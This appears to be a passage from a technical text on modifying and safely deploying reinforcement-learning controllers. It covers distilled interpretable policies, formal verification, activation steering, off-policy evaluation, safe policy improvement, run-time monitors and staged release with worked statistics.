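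Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements that could replace them. They estimated the effort of following a single decision by the time a computer takes to calculate one action, and the effort of reading the whole program by its size in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each calculation shown separately.

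They distilled about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, trees and small neural networks. Judged by computing time, trees were easier to follow than networks, because each decision skips most of a tree's branches. Judged by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because someone reading the whole program has to go through every branch. More readable policies didn't always earn less reward. On a simulated moon landing, a small network gave the best combination of reward and readability by both measures, while on Pong a tree did. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers.

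These measurements don't show how easily a person can adjust a policy. A network with two layers of four units is short and quick to compute, but an engineer can't tell which weight to change when a motor weakens.

Formal verification addresses safety more directly. The engineer specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a solver searches for any of those states in which the policy chooses one of those actions. For the moon lander, the engineer could check whether the policy ever pushes towards the ground when the craft is already low. If the solver proves it never does, the guarantee covers every state in the range, including those that no test has visited. This would be an excellent check after an edit or fine-tuning.

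Kohler and colleagues ran 500 random verification queries in each environment. Proofs took much longer for networks that scored as less readable. The experiment doesn't show that trees are quicker to verify, because it timed only networks. Verifying trees requires different software, so the times would not be comparable. Such proofs also concern only single actions. For example, the cart's no-push rule would pass a check that the motor stays off between 0.65 and 0.75, even though the rule leaves the cart stranded there.

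### Testing every edit

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026, under revision) makes trees smaller through a series of tested edits. It starts with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves distilled from a neural network. The main method counts how often the policy reaches each node, removes some of the least visited nodes and runs the new policy. If the reward falls too far, the method splits the group of removals in half and tries each half separately, which isolates the harmful ones. It records every accepted edit and its measured effect.

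Some rarely visited nodes turned out to be crucial. The performance difference lemma shows how this can happen. A wrong action in a rare state may greatly reduce the total reward, as when a robot has stumbled and needs to recover, or removing the node may make the policy revisit that state repeatedly. Visit counts in an old log are therefore a poor guide to how carefully to test an edit.

Ringer and Tokic limit both the reward lost in one round of edits and the total reward lost. Both limits are necessary. If an engineer allowed each edit to reduce reward by 5 per cent of its original value and set no overall limit, ten acceptable edits could halve it. The same limits would be sensible for hand edits and repeated fine-tuning.

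The rewards changed irregularly as the trees shrank. On a version of the moon-landing task, the average reward was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Individual runs varied widely, so part of this pattern may be chance, but no one could have predicted it from the size of the tree alone. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their measure of readability and have not yet tested it with people.

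### What readability cannot provide

A readable controller has to be good enough to replace the network, and for some tasks no such controller is available. INTERPRETER's 64-node programs fell short on Walker2d, Hopper and Tennis, and larger trees don't always solve the problem. The trees that Ringer and Tokic distilled, with up to 1,024 leaves, matched the network on some tasks but lost about half its reward on the hardest ones:

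| Simulated task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing, separate engine commands | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On Walker2d, an engineer who switched to the tree in order to correct a small fault would lose far more than most adjustments gain.

The inputs also have to be meaningful and complete. Kohler and colleagues note that if a list of objects in Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, the policy cannot learn to surface for air. An editor can't add that rule either, because the program has no variable for the oxygen level. In Ms Pac-Man, software that extracts the objects may treat the maze walls as background. A robot with a camera would often need another neural network to find the objects, and reading the program wouldn't reveal that network's errors.

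Readable parameters can interact as well. Suppose the engineer gives the weak cart a second gain, d, that pushes against its latest movement:

u = −kx − d(x − previous x)

With positive gains, the cart is now stable only if k + 2d is below 4. It remains stable if an engineer only doubles k from 0.618 to 1.236, or only sets d to 1.5. With both changes, k + 2d is 4.236, and the cart swings further from its mark at every step. Two engineers could each test one of these edits, find it safe and produce a dangerous controller when they combine them. The end weight that compensated for a wrong MPC model caused a milder version of the same problem when someone later corrected the model.

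A distilled copy can also mislead people about its source. Rudin and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, a secret formula used in American courts to predict reoffending. In their account, journalists built an approximation in which race was important and wrongly concluded that race was important in the same way in COMPAS. An engineer who reads a distilled tree to diagnose a network could make the same mistake. If the tree replaces the network, any differences between them also change how the machine behaves.

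People can read a controller correctly and still choose a bad edit, such as doubling the weak cart's gain to restore the simulated motion. In the divided kitchen, the scores of people who edited their partner's tree fell after the first round before rising again. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the teams were still working out a strategy. The group had ten people and showed no overall improvement, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test edits from confident people as thoroughly as any others.

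### Controls inside a neural network

Some researchers try to find usable controls in a network without replacing it. As a network calculates an action, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Activation steering changes some of these numbers while the network runs, without changing the weights.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to that corner instead. Predictions of the agent's choice based on three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, were right in 82 per cent of mazes, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing that it would go to the cheese.

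About halfway through the network, they found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a place they chose. This is an impressive answer to the objection that nobody knows which number in a network to change. However, some places were hard to reach, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 groups raised the average score for reaching the chosen square only from 0.647 to 0.695, and moving the real cheese worked better. The network must therefore contain other mechanisms they had not found.

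Later methods calculate the change instead of looking for it by eye. Many subtract the average activations of bad runs from those of good runs. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows why this can fail. Its agent could reach the goal by an upper or a lower route. The agent sees the same thing at the junction whichever way it goes, so the activations are identical and subtracting them gives zero. Averaging over whole runs gives a difference, but that difference reflects what the agent sees after choosing. Three such methods, including K-Steer (2025), hardly changed the route.

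Their own method uses the direction in which the activations h would have to move to make each chosen action more likely:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the agent observes, G is the return that followed under the new goal and b is a typical return, so actions followed by better returns than usual count positively. The controller adds αv to the activations at every step, and setting α to zero restores the original policy exactly. Before a run, the engineer can choose α to produce a given average change in the action probabilities. Poupart and colleagues compared methods with a requested change of 0.1, measured by KL divergence. Before adjustment, the agent took the upper route about 43 per cent of the time.

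| Method | Numbers stored | Upper route afterwards | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 484 | 83% | 0.091 |
| Low-rank changes (LoRA) | 76 | 75% | 0.138 |
| Policy gradient steering | 32 | 80% | 0.097 |

Two of the methods produced almost exactly the requested amount of change, even though the network was opaque. An engineer can therefore predict the average size of a change without a transparent structure. But that average covers many states, and the lemma shows that a policy can change little on average and still lose a lot of reward. The steering vector also applies in every state, so it is no more local than a new gain.

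Combining adjustments was less predictable. In a chess-playing network, Poupart and colleagues calculated separate vectors for three tactics. On its own, each vector raised the average log-probability of the right move in its own puzzles by 0.403, but with all three active, the gain was 0.804. The interaction helped here, but someone who had only tested the vectors separately would have predicted about half the combined effect. LoRA and fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

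When an engineer steers a robot, each change also affects what the robot observes next. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) therefore uses a second, small RL policy to choose new changes at every step. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that steering can improve the targeted behaviour, such as speed or height, while making the robot less able to complete its task. It also uses an RL policy, rewarded for both the targeted behaviour and task completion. These methods leave the original weights intact, but an engineer also has to test the learned policy that controls the steering.

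Controls built in before training can also have side effects. In Capone and colleagues' walking robot, changing the shared coefficients systematically altered the walking direction and also changed the speed, which had never been a training target. The researchers present this as a benefit, which it could be, but an engineer who wanted to change only the direction would have to check the speed.

### A fairer comparison

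None of these studies compares an edited transparent controller with a fine-tuned network on the same fault. Paleja and colleagues compare hand edits with RL, but on the same kind of tree. Poupart and colleagues compare steering with fine-tuning, but on the same network. For the robot soccer rules, the SMT-based repairs and the expert's tuning changed the same readable thresholds.

A direct comparison would have to separate readability from structure and make sure that no controller starts with an advantage. It could work as follows:

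1. Build four controllers with nearly equal returns on the same machine: a decision tree (readable but not structured), a feedback law with named gains (both), an MPC controller that uses a network to score its end states (structured but hard to read), and a neural policy (neither).
2. Introduce the same hidden faults for each, such as a weakened motor, a missing penalty and a sensor that misleads only in unusual conditions.
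3. Assign engineers at random to the controllers, with equal working time and equally many runs on the machine. Let some adjust the parameters by hand and others use an automatic method, so that the effect of the controller's form isn't confused with the effect of the method.
4. Before each test, ask the engineers to predict the new return and to list the cases in which they expect a change.
5. Measure all five properties on new starting conditions, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

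Swimmer might be a good first task because Ringer and Tokic's tree and network both scored 355 on it. Walker2d would be a poor choice because the tree's lower starting score would dominate the result.

The experiment would need about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With ten per group, as in the Overcooked study, it would have that chance only if the difference were about 1.3 standard deviations or more. If the feedback law did best and the tree did no better than the network, the advantage would probably come from parameters with known roles. If the tree did nearly as well as the feedback law, being able to read the controller would matter more.

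## Testing and releasing the adjusted controller

Adjusting a controller changes part of it, so its earlier record is only partial evidence of how it will now behave. The engineer should start with the tests that need the fewest resources and carry no risk, and send the controller back for more work as soon as it fails one.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original fault | An adjustment that doesn't work | Harm in other situations |
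| Regression set | Loss of skills the old controller had | Failures in situations nobody recorded |
| Varied simulators | Dependence on an exact mass, delay or friction | Faults that no simulator reproduces |
| Recorded real data | Strange actions in response to real observations | Results of actions the old controller never took |
| Limited real trials | Common failures on the real machine | Rare failures and slow wear |
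| Wider release | Rare conditions and differences between machines | Harm that happens before anyone can react |

### Old cases and varied simulators

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that the old controller handled well. For each case, the engineer stores the starting state, the simulator's settings and random seed, the old controller's return, and the largest drop in return they will accept. The engineer should check each case against its own limit, because the average return can improve even when one case has become much worse.

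When someone finds a new fault, they should add the conditions in which it occurred to the test set, so that a later adjustment can't bring it back unnoticed. Repeatedly choosing between versions by their results on this set gradually tunes the controller to it, so some cases should be held back until the final check.

The next step is to vary the simulator. On the cart, a gain of 0.781 performs better than the old 0.618 whenever the actuator's strength is below about 0.74, so it is better throughout the likely range if measurements put the strength between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding a one-step delay would show that a gain of 3 is stable only without the delay. Simulated scores predict real ones imperfectly, so a good result here justifies only moving on to the next test.

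### Estimating a return from old logs

Feeding logged observations to the new controller shows which actions it would change, but the log contains only the results of the old actions. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's return from such a log. The basic method, importance weighting, gives each logged run a weight:

w = [π'(a₀ | s₀) / π(a₀ | s₀)] × [π'(a₁ | s₁) / π(a₁ | s₁)] × …

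where π is the old policy and π' the new one. The estimate is the average of w × return over all the logged runs. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often counts twice. The engineer needs no model of the machine, because its transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the estimate is unbiased but that its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

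If the new policy makes every logged action in a 50-step run 1.2 times as likely, the run's weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and that single run could almost entirely determine the estimate. If the policy makes every action 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00001.

Such extreme runs are rare, but ordinary ones also cause problems. Suppose the old policy chooses between a soft and a hard push with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses the hard push 60 per cent of the time. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 logged runs of 50 steps then provide about as much information as 140 runs of the new policy. With 200 steps per run, they provide less information than a single run of the new policy would.

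*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. Estimates from data may not show this growth. In the survey's estimates from 100,000 simulated runs, the variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear.

A more basic problem is that many finished controllers always choose the same action in a given state. A log of the cart with a gain of 0.618 contains no push that a gain of 0.781 would make, except at the mark itself, so every weight is zero. The engineer therefore has to add some randomness to the old policy while recording the log. Even then, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), importance weighting works only for new policies very close to the old one.

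One remedy is to replace the product of past ratios with a single ratio that compares how often the two policies visit a state at a given step:

estimate = average over runs of Σ γᵗ × [d'ₜ(sₜ) / dₜ(sₜ)] × [π'(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)] × rₜ

where dₜ and d'ₜ are the probabilities of being in a state at step t under the old and new policies. The engineer has to estimate these probabilities, and the method requires a true MDP, so a hidden battery voltage could spoil it.

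The engineer can also estimate the old policy's action probabilities from the log, even if they are already known. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) shows that this lowers the variance when data are plentiful. With little data, estimating them adds a bias that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For a robot that makes hundreds of decisions per run, off-policy evaluation may help reject a bad adjustment, but it can rarely replace real trials.

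### Accepting a change only when the data support it

Safe policy improvement sets a standard for accepting a new policy trained on old data:

P(new return ≥ old return − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the loss the engineer will tolerate and δ the accepted risk of exceeding it. One approach calculates a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return and keeps the old policy unless the bound is higher than the old return. If the old return is 100 and the new estimate is 108 with a lower bound of 97, the old policy stays. When the bound comes from importance weighting, long runs make it too low to be useful.

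*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, which restricts the new policy according to how often each action appears in each state of the log. If an action appears fewer times in a state than a threshold, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the old one. The remaining probability goes to the action with the best estimated value among those with enough data.

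Suppose the old policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log contains them 200, 40 and 3 times. With a threshold of 10, C keeps its probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to whichever of A and B looks better.

In a small grid world, Laroche and colleagues repeated data collection and training 100,000 times. Ordinary training on the estimated model fairly often produced terrible policies, because actions seen only once or twice looked good by luck. A variant of SPIBB that is also allowed to reduce the probability of rare actions outperformed the old policy even in its worst 1 per cent of runs, although the proof doesn't cover this variant.

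The guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. The old policy scored 0.4 in the grid, and the best possible score was 0.6. The theory that SPIBB builds on would require about 8 million examples of every action in every state to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the experiments used thresholds such as 20 examples.

Knowledge of the machine can reduce the amount of data needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts of transitions that must share the same unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy floor. This reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in two of their test problems. But a wrong estimate then affects many states at once, and the worst runs lost more than the worst runs of ordinary SPIBB. The losses stayed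 within the guaranteed limit, but that limit was loose, at about 2,895 units of reward in one problem.

Where data are thin, SPIBB falls back on the old policy, which is a problem when that policy is the one being repaired. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by removing dangerous actions from both the old policy and the new one. They calculate a range of probabilities for each transition that is consistent with the log. From these ranges, they find each action's worst-case probability of leading the machine into an unsafe state before it reaches its goal, assuming it acts as safely as possible after that action. The "shield" permits only actions for which this probability is below a threshold.

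Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four simulated problems. Shielding helped most when there was little data. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every amount of data.

The engineer has to list the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible. The threshold also doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because a policy may take a new risk at every step. The threshold was 20 per cent in three of the problems. If no action meets it, the method permits the least dangerous ones.

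These methods mostly rely on counting discrete states, which a robot with dozens of continuous variables doesn't have. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural policies that continue to learn from new data, by keeping each update close to the current policy. Its algorithm matched or beat strong competitors on a set of 57 Atari games, but this doesn't show that it is safe on hardware.

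### Proving that a controller has a property

A formal proof about a controller is only as useful as the property it proves, the states it covers and the model of the machine it assumes.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which distils a neural network policy into a decision tree that is easier to check. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Smaller trees are quicker to check, and on Atari Pong VIPER produced a perfect player with 769 nodes, while plain Dagger needed 7,967.

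Bastani and colleagues also distilled a network into a 31-node decision tree for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver searched for any starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the paddle would miss the ball, and found one near the edge. The original network didn't have this fault. They added one condition at the top of the tree to choose a safer action near the edge. When they ran the solver again, it proved in under five seconds that the edited tree never loses.

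To cover games of any length, they needed to show only that the ball always comes back up within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. Their other proofs claim less:

| Controller | Property | Region | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | Never misses the ball | Ball starts in the upper half, within a range of speeds | Exact rules of the game |
| Cart with a pole | Pole stays nearly upright for ten steps | All four state variables within 0.05 of zero | Linear approximation |
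| Atari Pong | Small changes in the inputs don't change the action | Surroundings of five states | None |

For the last of these, checking the tree took under 3 seconds per state. A tool for neural networks, applied to a separately trained network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. These times are hard to compare because the tools differ. Kohler and colleagues note that choosing a set of properties that covers all the risks is still an unsolved problem.

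Verification can also measure how much of a region is unsafe. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) measured this for neural policies that steer a mobile robot around obstacles. Whenever the robot collided during training, their method recorded the state just before the collision and drew a small box around it in the space of sensor readings. It merged similar boxes and started some later training episodes inside them, less often as training went on.

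They then chose three of these boxes and calculated the percentage of each in which the trained network would command a speed high enough to cause a collision. TRPO is an algorithm closely related to PPO, and the versions with a collision limit raise the penalty for collisions while the robot exceeds the limit. Each cell gives the result without retraining in the boxes, then with it:

| Training algorithm | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
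|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| PPO with a collision limit | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| TRPO with a collision limit | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

Retraining helped in 10 of the 12 comparisons and hurt in two. The percentages are shares of a box's volume, so they equal the chance of a collision only if the robot visits every part of the box equally often. The check also covers only single actions.

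The retraining was also part of the original training, in a simulator that could restart from any chosen state. An engineer could retrain a finished policy the same way, but these results don't show what the policy might forget. Marzari and colleagues found that, on a simulated power grid, retraining in problem regions raised the share of training steps that broke the safety limit from 44 to 59 per cent with PPO and from 58 to 79 per cent with TRPO.

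### Monitors and fallback controllers

Tests will not find every problem, so real trials should begin with a run-time monitor that can switch to a trusted controller. Examples of such monitors are the supervisor of Lakhani and colleagues and the safety filter in *SLowRL*.

The monitor has to trigger while the fallback controller can still recover. The engineer should therefore test the fallback from the states in which the monitor will trigger, such as a robot already leaning over, as well as from a normal start. The monitor should also have its own sensor where possible, because a fault in a sensor it shares with the policy may keep it from triggering. During trials, every intervention should count as a failure of the adjusted policy. Otherwise the results will measure the fallback's performance as much as the policy's.

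### Where to compute the updates

If the controller will continue to learn after release, the engineer has to decide where the learning happens. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* compares three arrangements:

- A desktop computer runs both the policy and the learning, and exchanges actions and observations with the machine. Delays are unpredictable, so this suits only slow machines.
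- A board on the machine runs both. Most controller boards lack the memory and computing power, especially for off-policy algorithms.
- The board runs the policy, and a desktop computer learns from the data it sends and periodically returns new parameters. Learning then can't delay the control loop.

The third arrangement also lets the engineer test each new set of parameters before it reaches the machine. The process has to pause for these tests, because software that sends updates automatically would skip them. A machine that learns entirely on board may change its behaviour between runs, in which case the earlier tests were run on a different controller.

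MathWorks also lists intermediate tests for faults introduced by moving a policy to new hardware. The engineer can run the generated code in a simulation, then run it on the actual board against a simulated machine, and simulate the machine in real time on dedicated hardware. These tests can reveal rounding errors and missed deadlines, but not errors in the model of the machine.

### Releasing in stages

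Laroche and colleagues observe that most practical RL controllers run on many devices at once and nobody can patch them quickly, so a bad update could do damage for a long time. Updating a few machines first, ideally ones that differ in age and surroundings, is safer and allows a comparison with the machines left unchanged. Before the release, the engineer should write down which results will stop it, because people are tempted to explain away early failures.

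Rolling back to the old controller requires a complete copy of it, including any residual policy, the planner's value function and the code that scales the sensor readings. The engineer should practise the rollback on a real machine. The old controller still has its original fault, so the operators need to know which restrictions apply again after a rollback.

### A worked decision

Suppose the adjusted cart has passed the earlier stages and then completes 300 real trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

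p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. An engineer who repeated ten starting positions 30 times each would learn little about an eleventh. Any change to the controller resets the count. Trying many versions also weakens the test. If ten versions each fail in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

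If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. A plan that allows one failure from the start needs 473 trials for a bound of 1 per cent. If an engineer plans 300 trials and extends them to 473 only after a failure, a cart with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on what a failure does. Suppose 20 carts each make 50 runs a day, and a failure means someone has to push a cart to its mark. A 1 per cent failure rate would mean ten interruptions a day, which the operators consider too many, so the engineer first updates only two carts. At the same rate, those two would cause one interruption a day. If they complete another 2,700 runs without a failure, which takes 27 days, the bound falls to about 0.1 per cent and the engineer can update the rest. If a failure could injure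 someone, even 0.1 per cent would allow one injury a day across the fleet, so the carts would need a physical barrier or an independent emergency stop before any ran near people.
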